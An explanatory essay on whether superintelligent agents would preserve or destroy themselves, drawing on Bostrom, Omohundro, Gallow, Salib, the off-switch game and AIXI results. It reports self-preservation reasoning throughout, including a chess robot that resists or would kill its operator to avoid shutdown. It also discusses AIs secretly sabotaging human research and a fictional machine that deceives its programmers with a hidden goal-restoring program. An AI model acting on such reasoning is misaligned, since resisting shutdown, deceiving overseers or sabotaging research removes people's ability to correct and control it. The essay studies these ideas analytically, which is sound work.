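# Whether a superintelligent agent might destroy itself or pursue cosmic goals, and how far such agents can be predicted

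## Superintelligence, final goals and the reasons an agent has to stay in existence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Two opposite speculations are that such an agent might destroy itself, for instance because it judges its own existence to be dangerous, and that it might pursue goals on the scale of the universe, such as preventing heat death. Heat death is the state of a universe in which no usable energy differences remain. Nothing could then do work or run a computation, so any project that needs either would stop, unless physics allows some exception.

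Both speculations raise the question of how much people can know in advance about the goals of an agent smarter than they are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that it is unsafe to predict such goals by imagining what a very wise person would want. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may look very different to other humans, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

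It makes more sense, then, to treat the two speculations as conditional claims that an agent would destroy itself, or set out to save the universe, if it had a certain goal and pursued it competently. Such claims do not depend on whether anyone will build a superintelligence or on what it would want.

### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so getting money becomes an instrumental goal. If money stopped helping it to win, the robot would have no reason to keep collecting it.

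Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. Saying that the machine "wants" ice cream in this sense need not imply that it has an inner life. "Intelligence" also has a narrow meaning in this literature. Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves out wisdom and good character.

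A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's final goals. Since most actions can lead to more than one outcome, the agent needs probabilities too. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where each u is the utility of one outcome and each p is the chance that the action leads to it.

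Suppose each win is worth 1 to the chess robot. It can enter a local tournament, where it is sure to win 10 games, or a distant one, where it would win 30 but has only an even chance of arriving in time to play. The local tournament has an expected utility of 10. The distant one has 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so a robot that maximises expected utility chooses the distant one. If the chance of arriving in time falls to 30%, the distant tournament's expected utility drops to 9 and the robot enters the local one. Its final goal is the same in both cases, so an observer who knew the goal but not the odds could not have predicted the choice.

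It is an assumption that a highly capable machine would maximise expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended it with the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such an agent uses up time and energy driving in circles without ending up better off by its own standards, and a machine able to redesign itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also adopts the assumption but calls it substantive and is sceptical of such defences. He also points out that it concerns only how an agent pursues its goals and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. Conclusions about expected-utility maximisers apply to a real machine only to the extent that it behaves like one.

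### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom thought that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and he called this claim the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, an agent could be superb at reasoning about means and still want something absurd. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, in which nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

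The thesis is only about which goals a superintelligence could have. It doesn't assign a probability to any particular goal, and Bostrom adds in a note that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that, taken literally, it is false. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for an agent to function with. Anyone who denies the remaining thesis must hold that for some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could exist. Even a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would then fail to design a machine that pursues that goal. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily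 hard to believe. The thesis claims only that such machines are possible, and his argument for that is persuasive.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start. This is plausible for organisms, but it is a weaker objection to the thesis as Bostrom worded it, because an engineered mind need not share an organism's history. The objection is stronger when the question is which goals are likely, since the process that produces a mind may well favour some goals over others.

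Training is one such process. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that training would leave a highly capable system with wildly mistaken goals. It discusses a known case in which a simple trained agent collected keys and ignored the chests they were for, and observes that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The observation is fair, but an agent can understand what its trainers meant without having that as its goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims.

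If the thesis is right, an agent's final goal could be to stop existing or to hold off the heat death of the universe, but the thesis gives no reason to expect either goal.

### Survival as a means

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that even if intelligence does not determine final goals, observers can still predict some things about a superintelligence, because agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. This claim is called instrumental convergence, and its plainest example is the goal of staying in existence.

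In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a 2008 conference volume), Omohundro described "drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued for self-protection with a simple example. A machine can't play chess while it is off, so a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. Bostrom gives the argument in general form. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent's future actions could make the goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason now to make sure it will still exist.

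Suppose an operator is about to unplug the chess robot for good. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games, so its expected utility is 0. If it tries to stop the operator, it has a 20% chance of succeeding and going on to win 1,000 games. Resisting has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the robot resists, even though it will probably fail. Omohundro concluded from cases like this that if a robot expects its operator to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the operator, because a simple chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

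In this calculation, survival is worth only the games it makes possible. Now suppose that the operator is unplugging the robot to install a better one that would win 1,200 games, and that the robot's goal is for games to be won by any machine. Letting the operator proceed is worth 1,200. Resisting is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,200 = 1,160, so the robot gives way, although with the same final goal it would resist in the earlier case.

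Bostrom stresses that an artificial agent may place no final value on its survival and still care about it instrumentally under a fairly wide range of conditions. Humans find this hard to keep in mind because most of them also value their lives for their own sake. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull. Many people have the instrumental goal of filing a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it. The argument has kept the same form since. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a system needs to survive because it is still working in nearly all the futures where its goal is achieved. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence with no innate instinct for self-preservation.

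### From a reason to a prediction

An agent can have a reason to survive without being likely to try to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Survival can also require an agent to give up something it values more.

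Gallow then asks what an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires should expect the agent to do. He models this ignorance by giving each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies the agent, without favouring any world in advance, and works out which acts would be rational. In an online discussion of the paper, he explained that worlds where the agent dies early or never existed also get random numbers. On this model, observers should give a probability of at most 50% to the agent making choices that promote its survival. Gallow does find that the agent would have some general tendencies, including a bias against changing its own desires.

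Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's goals are drawn at random, which Gallow grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. People who build machines want particular things done, such as fetching coffee or winning chess games, and don't choose goals at random from all possible preferences. Most goals of that sort require a working machine, so the argument of Omohundro and Bostrom holds up well for them. Gallow's result undermines the more ambitious idea that rationality alone would push an agent towards survival whatever it wanted.

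A different difficulty, which Thorstad (2026) raises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that an agent may have several final goals, and survival may serve one while damaging another. Suppose the chess robot also has the final goal of respecting its operator's wishes, and any attempt to defy them subtracts 500. In the original case, with no replacement waiting, resisting is now worth 200 − 500 = −300, while doing nothing is still worth 0. To predict whether an agent will preserve itself, an observer therefore needs to know all of the agent's final goals and how much weight each one has.

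### Self-destruction and what resembles it

An agent destroys itself when it deliberately and permanently ends its own operation. If the agent has copies, it has destroyed itself in the full sense only when none of them is left to carry on. A chess robot that erases itself while a hundred duplicates play on has lost very little by its own standards. Bostrom notes that agents able to switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular body or copy, and that the continuity of their goals might then be a key part of what survival means. Omohundro likewise thinks the loss of one copy among many is less catastrophic, although each copy would usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

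When an agent accepts shutdown, someone else makes the decision and may later reverse it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose account Thorstad discusses, wants an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. An agent that manipulates a human into pressing the button is close to destroying itself. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, since he does not assume that it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Neutrality about the button is also hard to achieve. Thornley proved, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and how it chooses, that an agent able to influence the button will act to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself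 if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

An agent may also be indifferent to its own existence. In the speculative preprint *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) distinguishes this attitude from both deference to human correction and active self-termination. Mao defines an indifferent agent as one that values its continued operation only for what it contributes to its goals. The original chess robot fits this definition but still fights the operator.

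Inertia is the state of an agent that still exists but no longer acts on the world. An inert chess robot, for example, is powered and undamaged but makes no move. An onlooker might think it no longer works, but it could start playing again.

An agent that limits itself gives up some of its powers, or declines to acquire them, and goes on acting with the rest. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two goals that would directly cause this: using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Less peculiar goals can also lead an agent to limit itself. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without rivals might refrain from developing a technology because it foresees no use for it, because developing it would take too many resources, or because the technology could threaten its own internal stability. He also mentions the sea squirt as a similar case. Its larva swims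 until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further need.

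## When an agent's own goal would favour its destruction

An agent that maximises expected utility will destroy itself only if doing so has a higher expected utility than every alternative open to it. Those alternatives can include carrying on as before, repairing itself, asking for supervision and giving up a dangerous ability.

An agent's goal might favour its own destruction because its rewards favour an early end, or because it accepts a moral argument against existing. An agent with an ordinary goal and no opinion about existence might also have reason to destroy itself if it judges itself a danger to that goal. The usual argument that an agent should survive to achieve its goal would then favour its destruction instead. For example, if a chess robot cared about games won by any machine and expected its future self to sabotage the others, it would have a reason to shut down.

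### Four premises

The case for self-destruction by an agent that judges itself dangerous needs four premises:

1. The agent's continued existence threatens its own goal.
2. No milder remedy works.
3. The agent's end removes the threat.
4. Nothing worse replaces it.

If an agent survived but its goals changed, it could turn all of its abilities against what it wants now. Bostrom thinks that keeping final goals intact is in a sense an even more fundamental instrumental goal than survival, because an agent is more likely to work for its present goals later if it still has them.

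Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The argument about self-destruction can largely survive even if they are right. An agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes can count the damage its corrupted future self would do to the world when it decides whether to continue existing, just as it would count damage from any other cause.

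Whether destroying the agent would remove the threat depends on where the threat is. If the agent has already released faulty copies, or if someone can restore it from a backup, erasing the running version achieves little. It might even make matters worse, because the agent may be better placed than anyone else to find and delete the copies.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agent manages a nature reserve and wants as many species as possible to survive there. If it continues with its goals intact, the result is worth 80. If its goals become corrupted, it will use its control of the reserve to do great damage, worth −1000. If it ends now, the reserve gets by on the work already done, which is worth 10. With p as the chance of corruption, continuing is worth

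EU(continuing) = (1 − p) × 80 + p × (−1000) = 80 − 1080p

Ending is better when the value of continuing falls below 10, which happens once p passes 70/1080, or about 6.5%. At 7%, continuing is worth 4.4, so an agent with no other options would end itself even though it is 93% sure that its goals would stay the same.

The threshold is so low because the possible loss is so large. If a corrupted agent did damage worth only −100, the chance of corruption would have to exceed 39% before ending itself was the better choice. If it merely lost interest and left the reserve at 0, the threshold would be 87.5%. The case for ending itself therefore depends on a substantial chance that the agent would become the species' enemy, rather than just lose interest in them.

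Now suppose the agent can repair itself at a loss of 5, cutting the chance of corruption from 7% to 1%. Repairing is worth 80 − 10.8 − 5 = 64.2, far more than the 10 from ending itself. Even if the same loss of 5 only cut the chance to 6%, repairing would be worth 10.2, slightly more than ending itself.

The prospect of replacement can also keep an agent from destroying itself, because it makes the outcome of ending worse. Suppose there is no repair, but the agent's makers will respond to its disappearance by building another manager, just as capable and with a 10% chance of corruption. Ending is then worth 80 − 108 = −28. Continuing is worth 4.4, so the agent stays on even though it still thinks it is dangerous. If the agent is unsure whether it will be replaced and puts the chance at q, ending is worth 10 − 38q. This is below 4.4 once q exceeds about 15%, so above that level the agent still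 continues.

This objection is hard to answer, because people who have built one such agent know how to build another and presumably still want whatever they built the first one for. The agent could leave them a warning, which might help if they believed it. Otherwise it would have to stop them from building a successor, and it would probably need to keep existing to do that.

The numbers are invented. A superintelligence would have much more to lose by ending, but it would also do more damage if corrupted. If both the 80 and the 1000 grow a hundredfold while the value of ending stays at 10, the threshold rises only from 6.5% to about 7.4%. Greater intelligence probably has more effect on whether repairs are available, since an agent that is better at everything should also be better at finding and fixing its own faults.

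### The fear of changing back

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story in which a machine considers suicide for this kind of reason. At first the machine wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It realises that its programmers will probably turn it off, and that they would not believe a promise to care about them, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, expecting this to produce more paperclips than being turned off would. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three a weight of one third.

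By the time the machine is superintelligent, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. But its former self would have served that goal well by winning the programmers' trust and later restoring the goal, and it could have hidden a program to do this. The machine doesn't remember doing so, but its former self might also have planted false memories. It spends considerable computing power searching for such a program. It also briefly considers destroying itself, since a return to paperclip maximising would be terrible by its current goals, but decides that such a return is too unlikely for suicide to maximise utility.

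The decision has the same structure as the one in the nature reserve, with p below the threshold. The story gives no figure for p, and since it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often real agents would face such a choice. It shows how a machine that nobody designed to want self-destruction could come to consider it. It also shows a milder remedy, which is to search for a hidden program, since each unsuccessful search makes one less likely to exist. Miller and colleagues predict that many kinds of agent would take precautions against reverting to an earlier utility function.

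Goals can also go wrong without a hidden program, through a series of changes that each look sensible when made. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to make it binding, each gives the other's goal equal weight to its own. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks from working together are worth more than having any paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

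Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changed its goals, it should have added a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad by its original goal. This would have been a small sacrifice compared with ending its existence. An agent that could foresee the danger early enough to destroy itself could often foresee it early enough to take such a precaution, although its allies would then have less reason to trust that its new goals would last.

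### An agent that refuses to improve

An agent might also end up with different goals by making itself more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a capable agent would not necessarily improve itself whenever it could, because it would face its own alignment problem. It would have to make a more powerful system pursue the goals it wants pursued, and that system could threaten it in the same way that a superintelligence could threaten humans. Most writers on AI risk have assumed that a capable agent would take every chance to improve itself, since greater capability helps with almost any goal.

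Even if an AI copies its own objective into a new system, that system might not serve the original's goals. Salib gives two reasons. First, if the objective rewards a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the copy will want to maximise its own production and will compete with the original for metal. Second, what a system learns to value in training can differ from what the training rewarded. Suppose the original was rewarded for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It trains a better system on the same objective, and that system discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The new system makes more paperclips, but the original never cared about paperclips as such, so it would see the new system as a disaster. The same could happen if the original retrained itself instead of building a second machine.

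Suppose, adapting the nature reserve example, that the manager is in no danger of corruption if it stays as it is, so continuing is worth 80. An upgrade would double the value of its work to 160 but carries a 7% chance of corruption. Upgrading is worth 0.93 × 160 − 0.07 × 1000 = 78.8, slightly less than 80, so the agent refuses. At a 6% chance, upgrading is worth 90.4 and the agent goes ahead. Salib's conclusion therefore depends on how large the risk is compared with the gain, and he doesn't estimate either.

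Salib's argument supports the idea that an agent could reasonably fear what it might become. But on that argument, the agent could also decline the upgrade, a much milder remedy than self-destruction, and lose nothing it already has. Self-destruction becomes attractive only if the corruption would happen anyway, for instance because other people control the agent's training and intend to continue it.

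Salib accepts that an AI able to solve the alignment problem could improve itself without this risk, so his argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. He thinks that recognising the danger is easier than improving AI systems, since most people can follow the argument, and that solving alignment is hardest. If so, AIs at roughly human level would want to stop improving themselves until they had solved alignment. But he also thinks that superhuman AIs would probably solve alignment before humans did, so his argument is weakest for a superintelligence, the kind of agent that matters here.

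Salib also mentions, only in a footnote, that an agent that had solved alignment might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system it had created, if that system were perfectly aligned with the agent's highest priorities. Replacement would then be a reason for the agent to end itself, whereas in the worked example it was a reason not to. If the reserve manager could install a safer and more capable successor, and there was no use for two managers, ending itself would serve its goal best. However, it would be doing so to hand over its work, rather than because the world is better off with nothing in its place.

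Competition is another problem for Salib's argument. Humans keep developing AI despite the dangers partly because each developer expects others to continue, and AIs might end up in a similar race. He replies that AIs may cooperate better than humans because they might be able to inspect each other's code, an exact copy could partly infer its twin's plans, and there might be very few AIs at first. He also suggests that they could secretly sabotage human research to stop people from building more powerful systems. This is speculative, and he grants that without sabotage humans would probably keep building them. In that case, an AI could not prevent a dangerous successor by refusing to improve itself or by destroying itself.

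Copying might avoid this problem. An agent that makes a million exact copies of itself gains much more capacity without any new training, and all the copies start with its goals. Salib thinks they might still become rivals. Training usually rewards a system for what that system does, so he expects its goals to refer to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". Two copies with that goal would want different things. He may be right about some forms of training, but an agent could also have goals that don't refer to itself. If the reserve manager wants the species to survive no matter who saves them, its copies are allies. Even then, he warns, a large group can behave in ways that none of its members wants, as companies and governments sometimes do.

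### Letting someone else decide

An agent that doubts its own judgement can leave the decision to someone else. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a simple model of this in *The Off-Switch Game*, with one robot and one human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It moves first, and can carry out a plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The plan has some value to the human, which may be negative, and being off is worth 0.

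Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will allow the plan when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone instead of acting at once, because the human's choice depends on information the robot lacks.

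Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, so such a robot has no incentive to disable the switch or to switch itself off.

The result changes if the human is unreliable. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth half as much as acting, or 0.5, and the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, acting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and waiting for the coin toss is worth −2.5, so the robot switches itself off. The game comes closest to self-destruction in this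 case, where the robot expects its plan to do harm and can't rely on the human to judge it.

They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how strongly, on average, the human's choice responds to the plan's value, and C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The gain is measured against acting or switching off, whichever is better. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, and it turns negative if the robot is nearly certain or if the human's choices barely depend on the plan's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the original's assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error are typically unrealistic. It analyses the game for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and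 finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A machine made as uncertain as possible would be useless. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more cautious than that reduced its value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

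The model is much less reassuring about a superintelligence. It covers a single decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A superintelligence would have many other sources. It might come to know what people want better than they do, and a robot that is certain what a human wants will defer to her only if she never makes mistakes.

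The robot in the game is also unsure of its goal, because that goal is to serve someone else, whereas the reserve manager is sure that it wants species to survive. The manager might still let a human watch it for signs of corruption, if it trusted her to notice them. Self-destruction would then have to serve its goal better than this option too. The human could also switch the manager off, fix it and switch it back on.

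### Gallow's objection and a reply

Gallow's model of an agent with random goals counts against a general tendency to survive, so self-destruction may not be the exception it has so far seemed. For any two plans, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if it would survive under one and die under the other.

Gallow finds that an agent with random goals would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards those that give it more options later. Neither tendency reliably leads to survival. A novel and disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict, so it may leave less to chance by destroying itself than by surviving.

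He illustrates the preference for more choices with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, because it can stop safely at any of the ten rounds or never stop. Ten of the eleven begin with a pull of the trigger. If the agent is equally likely to adopt any of the plans and sticks to the one it adopts, it plays in the first round with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

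A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper replied that the result about pairs of plans addresses the wrong question. Any two complete plans could be equally attractive on average even if nearly all of the best plans begin with the same step. Suppose that destroying itself now leads to one outcome, and that staying alive lets the agent choose among nine others. Destroying itself has an even chance of being better than any given one of the nine, but only a one-in-ten chance of being the best of all ten. Otherwise, a surviving agent can choose something better. The commenter was discussing improving technology, but the point applies at least as well to survival, because a destroyed agent has no further choices.

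Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had described two competing tendencies. More plans begin with a step that opens up choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which tendency would be stronger in the commenter's first scenario. So, along with the objection about pairs of plans, the commenter offered a simpler scenario in which neither tendency applies, because every outcome is certain and the number of available actions stays the same.

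Tarsney defends instrumental convergence more formally, based on power. In his view, survival is useful because an agent that is destroyed loses all power to pursue its goals. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some sense, but also proves that observers can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The theory therefore predicts nothing in many situations. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, as a superintelligence might.

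This helps explain the roulette case, where the safe option leaves the agent alive but with nothing further to decide, and so with hardly any power. A superintelligence would rarely face such a choice. Staying alive would normally leave it with an enormous range of things to do, and then the reply to Gallow is convincing even if the agent's goals are random.

Gallow's way of drawing goals at random has a further weakness, because he assumes that learning how much an agent likes one possible world gives no information about how much it likes any other. Another commenter on the draft objected that agents would value similar worlds similarly, which seems right. If the reserve manager likes a world with 500 surviving species, it will like one with 501. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* agrees with Gallow's general point that predictions of power-seeking need substantive assumptions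 about the agents, and suggests that these may have to include technical assumptions about how the systems work.

Gallow's model offers little support for the idea that an agent would destroy itself because it is dangerous. If an agent with random goals can only destroy itself or continue, it will destroy itself about half the time. But it will do so because it happens to prefer a world without itself, whether or not it is a threat to anything.

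## How the scale of rewards makes an agent seek or avoid its end

The reserve manager could compare ending with continuing because its utility function assigned a value of 10 to the reserve without a manager. Many formal models of agents include no such value. In these models, an agent collects rewards while it exists and nothing afterward, so it treats its end as worth 0. Whether 0 is a good or bad result depends on the scale its designers chose for the other rewards.

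### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

Reinforcement learning is a framework for describing agents that learn from rewards, and also a method of training them. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its value is the total reward an agent following it can expect.

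If the process can go on forever, the total reward may be infinite, and the agent then cannot compare policies. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, or count them for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, points out that a factor of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance at each step that the process ends. On that interpretation, ordinary discounting already gives the agent's end a value of 0.

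AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is not told what environment it is in, so it starts with a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and shifts weight away from those that predict badly. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged across the hypotheses by weight. It can learn any environment that a program could simulate, so it serves as a model of ideal learning and planning. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

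### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a while, and no algorithm can identify all the ones that do. AIXI therefore has to use semimeasures, which are hypotheses whose probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, a semimeasure might give a 60% chance to a percept with reward 1 and a 30% chance to a percept with reward 0, and leave the other 10% unassigned.

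Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing 10% as the chance that the agent dies:

chance of death at the next step = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one possible next percept. Their reason is that the agent's policy picks an action only after a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. This definition covers more than destruction. It would also apply to an agent that was intact but permanently cut off from its senses.

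They compared it with a second model of death, a permanent state in which the agent receives the same percept at every step whatever it does. In Theorem 5 they proved that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the permanent state has a reward of 0. Any environment with missing probability can be copied so that the missing part goes to a death percept, which then repeats forever with a reward of 0. Every ordinary percept keeps its old probability, so it contributes as much to the total reward as before, and the death percepts contribute nothing. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and the agent acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody set one.

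### What happens when designers subtract a constant

Martin and colleagues first considered AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start, so that they could separate the agent's attitude to death from its beliefs about it. They assumed that AIμ always has at least one action whose value is not 0, since otherwise its choice of action would not matter.

By Theorem 7, if rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. Such an action has a value of 0, while some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. By Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative and some action brings certain, immediate death, AIμ will take such an action, because any action that doesn't has a value below 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as AIXI's normally do, but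 the best possible outcome when they range from −1 to 0.

Suppose an agent can end itself now or carry on for ten more steps, with a reward of 0.3 at each step and no discounting. Carrying on is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 and ending is worth 0, so the agent carries on. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step worth −0.7 and carrying on worth −7. Ending is still worth 0, because it brings no rewards to subtract from, so the agent now ends itself. The subtraction doesn't change the agent's abilities, its surroundings, or how it ranks one step against another.

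The change disappears if the designers put the dead state on the same scale. If it also gives a reward of −1 for each of the ten steps, ending is worth −10 and carrying on is worth −7. The agent carries on, and the difference is 3, as it was at the start.

In most of reinforcement learning, designers can add a constant to all rewards without affecting what the agent does, because every policy collects the same number of rewards. A dead agent collects fewer, so the constant matters. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still doesn't change the agent's choice. If every reward in the original example were ten times as large, carrying on would be worth 30 and ending would still be worth 0. But lowering each of the original rewards by more than 0.3 would make carrying on worth less than 0, so the agent would prefer to end.

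The self-destruction in this example, unlike the reserve manager's, happens because nobody thought to set a reward for the dead state. Designers who noticed the problem could correct it by setting that one reward explicitly.

Theorems 7 and 8 cover only actions that bring certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still take large risks with its life, as a variation on an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows. In the original example, one action safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by a half, the second by a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the risky action gave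 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step. The agent would also take the risk if the designers subtracted 2 from both of the original rewards, because always choosing the safe action would then be worth −1 and always choosing the risky one would be worth 0.

### The grid world

The same effect appears in an exercise from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which uses a world small enough to solve completely. In Gao's version, a robot starts in the top-left corner of a grid with three rows and four columns, one square of which is a wall. The bottom-right square is an exit worth +1, and the square above it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The robot also receives a fixed reward, normally a small negative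 one, whenever it enters a square that is not an exit.

If the fixed reward per step is above 0, the robot avoids both exits, because it gains from every step. With a penalty of less than about 0.02 per step, it heads for the +1 exit but takes no risk of slipping into the −1 exit, even if it has to bump into walls for a long time. With a penalty between 0.085 and about 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts some risk of ending at −1. Once the penalty exceeds 1.6284 per step, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit.

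A rough calculation that ignores slips shows why. From the top-right corner, the −1 exit is one move away, while the +1 exit is four moves away, through three other squares. With a penalty of 2 per square, the long route is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the robot does better to take the −1 exit. If the penalty is only 0.04 and the exits keep the same values, the long route is worth 0.88 and becomes the better choice.

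The robot is a useful check on the results about AIXI, because an ordinary computer can calculate the robot's best policy and the problem involves no missing probability. The effect requires only that an agent can stop its rewards or penalties by leaving.

### An agent that learns only from surviving

AIμ knows how dangerous each action is, but AIXI has to estimate the danger and can't learn from having died. Martin and colleagues compared AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version that has the same percepts in the same proportions but no chance of death. In Theorem 10 they proved that the ratio of the first belief to the second can never rise. The ratio falls every time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it.

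Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two environments, which are identical except that one is safe and the other carries a 10% chance of death at every step. After it survives ten steps, the probability it assigns to the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 26%. After fifty steps, that probability is about 0.5%. If the environment is in fact risky, the agent's chance of dying at the next step is still 10%.

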